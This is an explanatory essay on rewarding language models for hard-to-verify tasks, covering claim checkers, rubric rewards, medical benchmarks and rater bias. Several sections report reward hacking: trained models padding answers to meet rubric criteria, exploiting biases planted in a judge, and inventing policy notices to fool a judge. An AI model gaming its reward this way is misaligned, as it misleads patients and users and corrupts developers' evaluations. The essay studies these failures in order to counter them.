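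HERO is also indirect evidence about mixed tasks. All its test problems had reference answers, and "hard to verify" meant that the answers came in formats that simple programs match badly. The reward model was mostly estimating correctness, not taste. Tao and colleagues don't claim to have solved open-ended writing, and nobody has shown that the method works on advice to patients. Applying it to the patient's case would mean using the critical claims as the check and confining the raters' judgement to ranking replies with the same result on that check, so that the charming reply could never outrank one whose critical claims were right.

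### True claims that mislead

All of these methods assume that developers can check claims separately from the way a reply presents them. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tests this assumption by rearranging true statements. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later leaves him and goes out with John. Telling the same events in another order suggests that her outing with John provoked the violence.

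The researchers took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and had a language model split them into events and retell the events in the wrong order. They measured how often various scorers ranked a faithful summary above a misleading one, where guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%. The best scorer, GPT-4o mini reading the whole text at once, reached 64.2%. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may do better, but a stronger model wouldn't help a method like FActScore, which discards the order of events before checking anything.

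The order of events is a fact, so it can be checked too. The researchers' own scorer does this and outperforms the other claim-by-claim methods by over 8%. Errors of emphasis are harder to catch. A reply to the patient could describe three rare complications of the operation in vivid detail and mention the tablets' most common side effect in half a sentence. Every claim would pass, and the reply would also pass a checklist that covered only whether it mentioned each risk.

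A developer can turn part of this problem into a factual question by asking some patients to read the reply and estimate how likely each complication is. If they think a 1% risk is nearer 20%, the reply has misled them even though every sentence is true. This test would catch false beliefs about the numbers, but it would miss the effect of tone, which can steer readers towards different choices even when their beliefs are identical.

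### Which facts matter is a judgement

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the original: there is no debate about whether a source supports a fact, every fact counts equally, and information in the source doesn't conflict. Medical advice can violate all three. Two guidelines may disagree, and a wrong opening time is less serious than a wrong dose.

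Marking critical claims solves the problem of equal weights, but it relies on someone's judgement. Claims about a dangerous bleed are easy to mark because nobody would want to risk one, but other markings depend on the patient. A small risk of permanent hoarseness from the operation may hardly matter to one patient and decide the question for a singer. The singer's values then help determine which facts belong in the gate, before any rater has judged the reply. So the developer can't fix the whole list of critical claims in advance, and the reply has to draw out what she cares about.

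Work that looks entirely checkable also contains judgements. Critics of Jan Leike's optimism about automating alignment research point out that a model writing research code makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which odd patterns to mention. The code may pass all its tests while those choices lead readers to the wrong conclusion. The critics add that nobody can review every such choice, and that closely related models may all make the same mistakes. Leike responds that most of these choices arguably don't matter much. He is probably right, but someone still has to identify the few that do. Rerunning the analysis with different reasonable choices would help show whether the conclusion depends on them, although a team that uses the same model for the rerun may miss alternatives the model never generates.

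### Why an incomplete split still helps

Even an incomplete split is useful. Without one, a model can win approval with invented evidence, false reassurance, selective emphasis or a pleasant manner. A claim checker makes invented evidence and false reassurance much less likely to be rewarded, and raters who no longer have to look up side effects have more time to notice selective emphasis.

In the earlier example, raters approved 60% of the persuasive wrong answers, which left right answers with an advantage of only 0.4. Suppose a checker now rejects 80% of the wrong answers before anyone rates them, and passes all the right ones. Raters then approve only 12% of all the wrong answers (0.2 × 0.6), and the advantage of right answers rises to 0.88.

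Training will then favour whichever wrong answers the checker misses, so the 80% figure will change. A developer should regularly have experts read a random sample of the replies that passed, both as a whole and claim by claim. When they find a reply that misled people with true statements, they can add the missing context to the facts that later replies must include.

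## How rubric rewards work

A list of facts that every adequate answer must include is a simple rubric. Developers add criteria for reasoning, tone and style so that one scoring method covers both the factual parts of a task and the parts that require judgement. An AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the judge's marks into a reward.

### Who writes the criteria

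Rubrics written by experts are the most trusted, but they are expensive. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a test of medical answers. A language model can write rubrics more cheaply, working from the request alone, from a reference answer, or by comparing better answers with worse ones. The survey warns that a bad rubric can be worse than none because it can mislead the scorer.

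Some teams have a language model draft the criteria and experts revise them. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. A language model drafted the new criteria with sources, and specialist physicians adopted its proposal for 80.7% of them and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. This saved a lot of work, though reviewers can easily approve a sensible draft without noticing what it leaves out.

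A criterion should also include all the information the judge needs to apply it. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tell their rubric writer to avoid criteria like "names the capital of Canada", because the judge would have to supply the answer. The criterion "says that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" leaves less room for error.

### From marks to a reward

The judge usually gives each criterion a 1 if the answer meets it and a 0 if it doesn't. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and mark $c_j$, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

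$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose the rubric for the patient choosing between an operation and tablets has three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the model writes four replies:

| Reply | Warns about her blood thinner (5) | Compares success rates (3) | Acknowledges her fear (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | 0.7 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.5 |
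| D | No | No | Yes | 0.2 |

If a reply earned a reward only when it met all three criteria, every reply would get 0 and the model would learn nothing. With the rubric, the GRPO formula gives A an advantage of about +1.26, B and C +0.14 each, and D −1.54. But B and C tie even though only C warns her about a dangerous interaction. A gate on that criterion would separate them.

HealthBench also includes criteria with negative points. If one of these criteria deducted 4 points for telling the patient to stop her blood thinner without asking a doctor, and reply A told her to do that, its score would fall from 0.7 to 0.3. The denominator counts only the positive points.

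*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the weighted share "explicit aggregation" and compares it with an "implicit" method, in which the judge reads the answer alongside the whole rubric and gives one overall score from 1 to 10. The developer then rescales that score to between 0 and 1. The judge might give C a 6 and B a 3 because it recognises the danger, but the developer can no longer see how much each criterion contributed.

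A single correctness test is a rubric with one criterion, whose weight cancels because $w_1c_1/w_1 = c_1$. If the criterion is "the final answer matches the key", the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, as in ordinary training on arithmetic problems. Gunjal and colleagues therefore treat rewards from checkable outcomes as a special case of rubric rewards. The formula is the same, but an AI judge's scores are still easier to exploit than a program's comparison of two numbers.

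### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. Both models could see reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

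They compared this with asking the judge for a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, with or without a reference answer. They also tried one generic rubric for every question, with criteria such as being concise and containing correct information. The generic rubric did worse than the question-specific ones because it missed what each question required.

The implicit method did best overall. Compared with ratings that used neither a rubric nor a reference, it achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain could reflect its biases. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but more trustworthy because those questions have an answer key. Gunjal and colleagues later presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

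A further experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | Without reference answers | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Using a rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and using both added 12. A developer who already has good reference answers should therefore expect a rubric to help less than the headline figure suggests. The physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers.

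The importance labels made little difference. In another comparison, the model scored 37.2% with them and 38.8% without, but only 34.9% when the rubric kept just the essential criteria. Covering more of the qualities of a good answer seems to have mattered more than weighting them correctly.

### How well physicians and the judge agree

HealthBench's physicians worked across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each of their criteria is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following. To test the AI judge, GPT-4.1, HealthBench's developers collected physicians' marks on a set of 34 shared criteria.

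*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with one another 55–75% of the time, and with the AI judge at about the same rate. Raw agreement was somewhat higher, so that range probably comes from a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. Physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which were marked by two physicians. But they marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is a kappa of roughly 0.36.

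The judge therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. This is a reasonable standard for a substitute grader, but it doesn't show that the judge is right when physicians disagree, or that the criteria reward the right things.

Clearer, more complete conversations could probably reduce some of the disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, they split on 13.4%. But these differences explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written conversations wouldn't remove most of it.

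### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Zhang and colleagues analysed which scoring errors do the most damage. They start from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, the ideal trained model has probabilities

$$\pi_r(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

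where a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the original model's answers have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula multiplies the probability of an answer with a reward of 1 by about 22,000 and that of an answer with a reward of 0.5 by about 148, before rescaling the total to 1. Answers from the top tenth then make up 63% of what the trained model writes, and answers from the bottom half make up less than 1%.

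A rubric that confuses bad answers with mediocre ones does little harm because the trained model rarely writes either, but one that confuses excellent answers with good ones affects most of the model's output. In the researchers' calculations, a scorer that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible win rate after a moderate amount of training. Giving a terrible answer a top score is also damaging, because the formula uses the score the answer received.

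A rubric written from the prompt alone often gives several strong answers the same score. Zhang and colleagues refine the rubric by collecting answers from stronger models and scoring them all. They then show the top two to GPT-4.1, which turns the difference between them into a new or sharper criterion, and repeat the process with the revised rubric. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned.

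The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics at different stages of refinement. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a wider range of strong models in the last row. On medical questions, the results were:

| Rubric used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
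| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined on one pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined on four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined on four pairs of great, varied answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers gave a win rate of 25.8%, so the unrefined rubric was less useful than imitation. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The researchers chose this design to isolate the effect of refinement, but it means the win rates measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences rather than people's. The HealthBench scores are better evidence of real improvement because they rest on physicians' criteria.

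Even refined rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference between two strong answers less than half the time, counting ties as failures. The initial rubrics matched it 40.3% of the time, and refinement on four pairs raised this to 48–49%.

### A rubric for every piece of writing

Rubrics have also produced large gains in open-ended writing. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) assembled about 19,000 writing requests and had Qwen3-32B write a rubric for each. The model first proposed 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, then merged them into five to eight and described what each level of success looks like. For an argument, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant and whether it supports the conclusion.

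The model in training receives the rubric before it writes, and Qwen3-32B scores the result against the same rubric. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.713 to 0.871 on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing requests. The model outscored both its grader, Qwen3-32B (0.788), and the much larger Kimi-K2 (0.859). A 4-billion-parameter model trained with rubrics written in one step scored 0.097 lower than one trained with rubrics built by the full three-step method.

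An AI critic gave these scores, so the small model may have learned what AI critics score highly as well as how to write. Zhao and colleagues also tested the improvement with four AI evaluators and four human experts, and report that it was robust across evaluators.

### The two roles of a criterion

A rubric can require a recommendation for urgent imaging in the same way that it requires vivid description, but different evidence would justify the two criteria. In a hard-to-verify task, a criterion replaces a check that someone could make. For example, rewarding a reply for recommending urgent imaging makes sense if patients with the symptoms described do better when they get it, and hospital records could show whether they do.

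In an evaluative task, a rubric criterion expresses someone's theory of what makes the work good. Vivid description may be common in admired stories, but a developer can find out whether it deserves points only by asking suitable readers about more stories. If the readers disagree with the rubric, the developer has to decide whether to trust them or the rubric's author.

As with whole tasks, how easy a criterion is to mark is separate from whether it is a matter of judgement. A program can count a sonnet's lines, but the count doesn't establish that a fifteenth line would make the poem worse. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria for questions about images by how to mark them. If a program can check a criterion, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares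 the two. An AI judge marks the "fuzzy" criteria. This is a good way to reduce marking errors, but a fuzzy criterion can still concern a fact, such as whether an answer describes the picture correctly in different words from the reference.

A criterion's wording is also a poor guide to its role. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify HealthBench's shared criteria, and the majority vote labelled about 70% of them "normative" rather than factual or procedural. But a criterion such as whether a reply was "appropriately urgent" may still stand in for the factual question of whether a delay would harm the patient.

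Hisada and colleagues describe a translated rubric that could penalise a true statement about a cough syrup's ingredients, because the Japanese product has a different formula. Physicians adapted the rubrics to correct such errors. When the researchers scored the same answers with the translated and adapted rubrics, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria, compared with 7.3% when they repeated the grading without changing the rubric. The physicians also improved wording and structure, so not every change corrected a fact.

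A rubric can also be checked against further human judgement. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then compared the AI judge's scores with held-out expert grades before using the rubric in training. The reward also included whether the search found the answer, which can be checked as a fact. A rubric for stories could pass the same comparison with held-out grades, but there would be no search result to check.

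### One published rubric, classified

Gunjal and colleagues include a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a calculated total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), a unit for amounts of dissolved salts, but recommends starting with about 150 to avoid correcting the acidity too fast.

| Criterion | Weight | What could validate it |
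|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the total dose | 5 | Fact: patients' blood tests after treatment |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in four hours | 5 | Fact: how patients fare on that dose |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results accurately | 3 | Fact: the figures in the question |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risk | −1 | Fact: the harm from rapid correction |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | Judgement about what a good explanation needs |
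| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | Judgement about what a good explanation needs |
| Says that the test result indicates severe acidosis | 2 | Judgement about whether it is worth mentioning |

The last three rows could move to the factual side if the developer defined success differently. If the purpose of showing the steps is to help doctors catch mistakes, the developer could give some doctors replies with the steps and others replies without them, then count the mistakes each group misses. Without such a purpose, the criterion is a view about what makes a good explanation.

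The positive weights add up to 22, of which 13 belong to factual criteria. A terse reply that meets only those criteria scores 13/22, or 0.59. A reply that explains everything well but recommends the wrong first dose scores 17/22, or 0.77. Training used weights based on the four labels instead, but the two replies rank in the same order under those weights.

The factual criteria need checking too. GPT-4o could see the reference answer when it wrote this rubric, so if 150 mEq were the wrong dose, the rubric would reward the mistake. In the science set, one question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric copies the word and gives 4 points for explaining what they do. A chemist could easily correct that criterion, but as written, a model that objected to the word might lose the points.

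## What is lost when judgement becomes a checklist

A chemist can correct a bad criterion in a science rubric, but corrections may never produce a complete rubric for a good story. Philosophers and teachers argued about this long before anyone trained language models on rubrics.

### The argument in principle

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley argued that no set of non-aesthetic features guarantees an aesthetic verdict. Non-aesthetic features are those people can notice without special taste, such as a pale colour, a short sentence or a rhyme. Thin lines and pale colours may make one drawing delicate and another merely faint, and it takes taste to tell which.

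Applied to rubrics, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge without taste can mark a criterion only if it describes a non-aesthetic feature.
2. No set of non-aesthetic features guarantees that a work is good.
3. So an answer can meet every criterion such a judge can mark and still be bad.

A developer can avoid the conclusion by using a judge with taste and adding a criterion like "the prose is graceful". But marking that criterion takes much the same taste as judging the whole piece, so that one line of the rubric still contains the hard part of the judgement.

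Royce Sadler, who studied university assessment, found in 2009 that marks built up from preset criteria and a marker's overall judgement come apart. This can happen for several reasons:

- A marker may recognise an important merit or fault only on meeting an essay that has it, when the list is already fixed.
- Criteria such as "clear" and "well organised" overlap, so one virtue can earn marks twice.
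- Two markers can both accept the criterion "coherent" and mean different things by it.
- The value of one feature can depend on which others are present.

The last of these is a problem for any formula that adds up weighted marks. Suppose a very short story works if its opening and ending are both comic or both sad, but fails if they differ. Let a comic opening earn $a$ points and a comic ending $b$. The all-comic story scores $a+b$, the all-sad story scores 0, and the two mixed stories score $a$ and $b$. The all-comic story beats both mixed ones only if $a$ and $b$ are positive, but the all-sad story beats them only if $a$ and $b$ are negative, so no choice of weights ranks both working stories above the mixed ones.

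A third criterion requiring the ending to match the opening would fix this example. But ten features form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a rubric writer would have to guess in advance which combinations matter.

The usual reply is that a rubric only has to help the judge, not define quality. A teacher can use a list to check that they have considered the evidence and structure, then grade the essay as a whole. Even a teacher who just adds up the marks for each item may rank essays fairly well, because good essays usually have the listed features.

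I think this reply works for essays that already exist. It is much weaker for training, which makes a model produce more of whatever the rubric rewards. Features that accompany good work in ordinary essays may not do so once essays are selected for having them.

### Separating the judge's errors from the rubric's gaps

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues designed experiments at the data company Scale AI to separate these two causes.

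They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with one AI judge supplying the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between the two sets of marks had to come from the judges. To look for gaps in the rubric, they had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it.

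Every 25 training steps, they measured the training judge's errors as the share, by weight, of its newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, that share grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. When the stronger gpt-oss-120b was the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

Of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge might give full credit for "warns about the blood thinner and tells her to call her doctor" when the reply only gives the warning. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types occurred in nearly the same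 proportions.

The panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other. There is also independent evidence that weak judges do damage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a rubric judge by adding 0.5 to the score of any answer with a chosen quality, such as self-praise. The model they trained learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. According to Gupta and Joshi, this took between 68 and 478 steps, and the model took longer to find biases less connected with the task.

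### What the judges preferred without the rubric

A better judge reduced the first problem, but it left the second. In the medical run with the strong judge, panel models using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model had got worse:

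| Quality rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the mix of criteria in the rubrics is a plausible cause. When an AI model classified 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was on those that rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of layout. Only 8.6% was on those that depended on the answer being correct or avoiding a fault. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

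Longer answers contained more false claims. When the researchers followed the same questions through training, answers that met more of the "include this" criteria tended to contain more errors, although the share of claims that were wrong was nearly the same. An answer that grows from ten claims with one error to thirty with three has the same error rate and may meet many more criteria, but it gives the patient three false statements to act on instead of one.

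In effect, the experiment compared a detailed rubric for each question with a short general one that already named the faults to look for, rather than with free judgement. The judges without the detailed rubric still had to rate five named qualities, including concision and relevance, before giving an overall score. Their instructions also told them to rate a long list containing several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The results show convincingly that the detailed rubrics missed those faults, but not that patients or doctors would prefer the original model, because no person compared the answers and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

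On questions from HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, the same trained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but the panel's overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link this milder result to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoiding faults. But they had not trained this model on HealthBench's rubrics, and the panel did not see them when rating the answers. The smaller fall in the ratings must therefore have another cause, perhaps that answers to these questions became only about two-thirds longer.

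### What a repair can reach

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise padding and errors, but they didn't test this, and they point out that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A developer can write one broad criterion, such as "contains nothing irrelevant", to cover thousands of cases. But to apply it, the judge has to consider the whole answer and decide what the reader needed, which is the kind of judgement the list was supposed to replace.

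In September 2026, Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group, announced a lighter-weight measure called rubric dropout. It targets training runs in which the judge's scores keep rising while true quality declines, and Scale Labs describes it as a one-line change that mitigates the problem with almost no overhead. The name comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Rubric dropout presumably hides some of the criteria at random.

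Randomly selecting criteria from a rubric could make a model less dependent on the few that the judge marks badly, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. If none of a rubric's ten criteria penalises padding, no random selection from those ten will penalise it either.

Mahmoud and colleagues developed a warning sign that has the same limit. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, this measure closely tracked the panel's rubric scores, and under a weak judge it stopped improving around when those scores peaked. A developer can therefore use it to decide when to stop training, without paying for a panel. But because it tracks how well answers meet the rubric,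 it can fail to reveal a problem when the rubric itself rewards the wrong things.

### Prose as the hard case

It is harder to say what is wrong with fluent, empty writing, often called slop, than to describe a missing penalty for false claims once someone notices it. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) divides slop into dimensions and matches them to automatic measures where possible. To test the scheme, expert writers marked individual passages in texts that included 150 news articles.

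Researchers at Meta tested whether AI judges can recognise expert prose. They removed a section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then compared the two versions in both orders. According to Novaknown's news report *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a rubric for the task, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

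These figures are not error rates, since a published introduction can be poor and a replacement could improve on it. But Meta's researchers found that the rubrics tended to penalise deliberate omissions and reward breadth and surface fluency. An introduction that saves technical details for later loses points when the rubric lists those details. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same bias towards inclusion in medicine, and it appears here even though the two texts were about equally long.

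The researchers then revised the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' passages scored higher than the models'. Over seven rounds, the average gap on papers set aside for checking went from 4.2 points in the models' favour to 2.76 in the experts' favour. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents training on such expert-aligned rubrics as a way to help AI research agents communicate better with people.

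This is a sensible answer to Sadler's first problem, because the missing criteria come from comparing real pieces of work instead of guessing in advance. But the revisions succeed when human passages win, so the rubric could end up rewarding signs of human authorship that have nothing to do with quality, such as an abrupt transition. The small check used passages from only thirteen papers, eight of which were used for the revisions.

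The team trained Qwen3.5-27B against the learned rubrics, and its scores rose on all three kinds of writing. Across three rubrics, its lowest score for paper sections was 9.6, on a scale where the human passages score 10. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below the 7.9 that GPT-5.6 scored without this training. The researchers partly attribute the small gain to the weaker model that judged the Wikipedia articles during training, and they acknowledge that the learned rubrics may favour their own model.

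People made only 38 judgements. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's sections of their own papers to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and readers preferred its stories by 19 to 1. Even with so few judgements, a result of 16 to 2 or better would occur less than once in a thousand tries if judges had no preference and each choice were independent. The bigger weakness is that the human judges compared two versions of Qwen, so their choices don't show whether the trained model writes as well as the experts. The only evidence for that comes from AI judges using Meta's rubrics. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless claimed on X that the team had solved the slop problem.

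### Two ways to keep the overall verdict

A developer can also do without criteria and ask which of two pieces is better. A single comparison gives a coarse reward, but comparing a piece with several ranked references gives a finer one. Suppose a panel of experienced readers ranks seven stories written for the same brief. An AI judge compares a new story with the middle one, then with the middle of whichever half it falls in, and so on. Three comparisons place it in one of eight possible positions. If it ranks above five of the seven, its reward is 5/7, or about 0.71.

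Nobody has to explain why the third story is better than the fourth, so this method can reward qualities that aren't on any list. Before training, the developer can also test the judge by having it compare the seven references with one another and counting how many of the 21 pairs it ranks the same way the readers did.

Meta's first result shows why that test is necessary. Even when making overall comparisons, its judges chose the AI-written sections up to 84.6% of the time. Dropping the rubric made the preference less lopsided, but it didn't make the judges better at recognizing good writing. A model can also fool a judge that compares pairs, as happened with the model that answered writing requests with invented policy notices. References stop helping once every new story beats all seven, because the new stories then all get the same reward. The readers then have to rank some better reference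 stories.

The other method trains the reward model on experts' corrections. A professional writer improves a model's draft, perhaps by cutting a meaningless metaphor, and the draft and the edited version form a preference pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on professional writers' edits in 2025. An editor often fixes a sentence without being able to state a rule that covers it, and this method makes use of that skill. The two versions also share a subject and most of their words, so fewer irrelevant differences can distort the training.

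*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes how reward models tend to mistake superficial features, such as length and formatting, for the causes of quality. This can happen when a reward model learns from drafts paired with their edited versions. If editors shorten 80% of the drafts, a model that always picks the shorter version is right 80% of the time without having learned anything about prose. A developer can catch this by testing the model on drafts that editors made longer. Edits are also mostly local. A writer may improve forty sentences of a story but leave its dull plot alone, and a reward model can't learn anything about plots from that pair.

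Both methods need experts' time, and neither gives a reason for a particular score. A writer who wants to dispute a reward of 0.71 can only point to other stories and argue that the ranking is wrong.

### What rubrics offer in return

With a rubric, the reward is calculated from separate marks. A judge that gives a single overall score can also write an explanation, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached the score. If a rubric gives a reply 0.5 because the judge missed its warning about the blood thinner, a doctor can point to the warning, correct the mark and recalculate the reward. People who will be affected can also object to a criterion before training starts.

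Named criteria can direct a judge to faults that a total score would hide. Li and colleagues had an AI agent build test tasks and an AI judge review them on points such as correctness and feasibility. In one case, the models attempting the tasks scored nearly perfectly, which could have meant that the tasks were easy. The judge reported that a supporting file gave away the answers and quoted the line, so anyone could check the claim against the file.

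Researchers can also check a written rubric for faults in ways they can't check a reader's general impression. *RIFT*, by Qi, Dickens and colleagues, describes eight ways rubrics fail. *RubricRobustness* tests the grading itself. It damages answers that already have a score by reversing statements, removing parts and adding irrelevant text. A developer can run the same test before training. If an answer meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria and still scores 0.7 after someone adds 500 words about the weather, the rubric doesn't penalise padding.

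Consistency is a smaller benefit. A judge applies the same criteria to every answer to a question, so it is less likely to reward warmth in one reply and brevity in the next. But judges can be consistently wrong, as Meta's were when they preferred the AI-written sections in every comparison under the first rubrics.

Rubrics also take little compute to apply. Gunjal and colleagues found that a rubric lets a small judge model approach the accuracy of a much larger one, which matters when a training run has to score hundreds of thousands of answers. Accuracy on a fixed test may understate the value of rubrics. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, a standard test of scorers, but trained better models. One possible reason is that a reward model can learn accidental features of its examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that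 rubrics can draw on answers from stronger models while staying insensitive to such features, because a criterion about urgent imaging does not depend on the phrasing typical of a particular model.

Checklists are easy to apply consistently, which helps most when the criteria rest on facts. A hospital can justify a rule that every reply must mention any dangerous drug interaction, and patients benefit when graders apply it every time. A rule that every story must contain a vivid description is just as easy to apply consistently, but it would mark down a good writer who left the description out on purpose.

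## Which mix of approval and checks each kind of task needs

Hiring more graders helps when their mistakes are unrelated. It won't reveal a bad rule that they all apply, because they will still agree with each other. A developer should therefore divide the budget between graders and checks according to which kind of error is likely on the task.

### Bias and noise

The rating that person $i$ gives to answer $y$ has three parts:

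$$a_i(y) = t(y) + b(y) + e_i(y)$$

The target, $t$, is what the rating should measure. The shared bias, $b$, is the error that all the raters make, such as falling for the same convincing mistake. The noise, $e_i$, is rater $i$'s own error, from tiredness or haste, and averages zero. If a single rater's noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, averaging $n$ raters' scores reduces it to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but does not change the bias.

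Suppose a right answer deserves 7 out of 10, and raters are unbiased about it. A wrong answer deserves 4 but hides its error so well that everybody overrates it by 4 points, which brings it to 8. If each rater's noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, more raters have this effect:

| Raters per answer | Noise left in the average | Bias towards the wrong answer | Chance that the wrong answer scores higher |
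|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 4 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4 | over 99.9% |

The right answer wins by chance about a third of the time with one rater and almost never with a hundred, so the extra ratings only make the training more consistently wrong.

A bias in the reward does harm when it favours some answers over others. A bias that applies equally to every answer, such as raters scoring everything one point too high, doesn't change what the model learns, because the GRPO update subtracts the average reward.

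Panels of AI judges are a cheap way to collect more ratings, but the judges share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth

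$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

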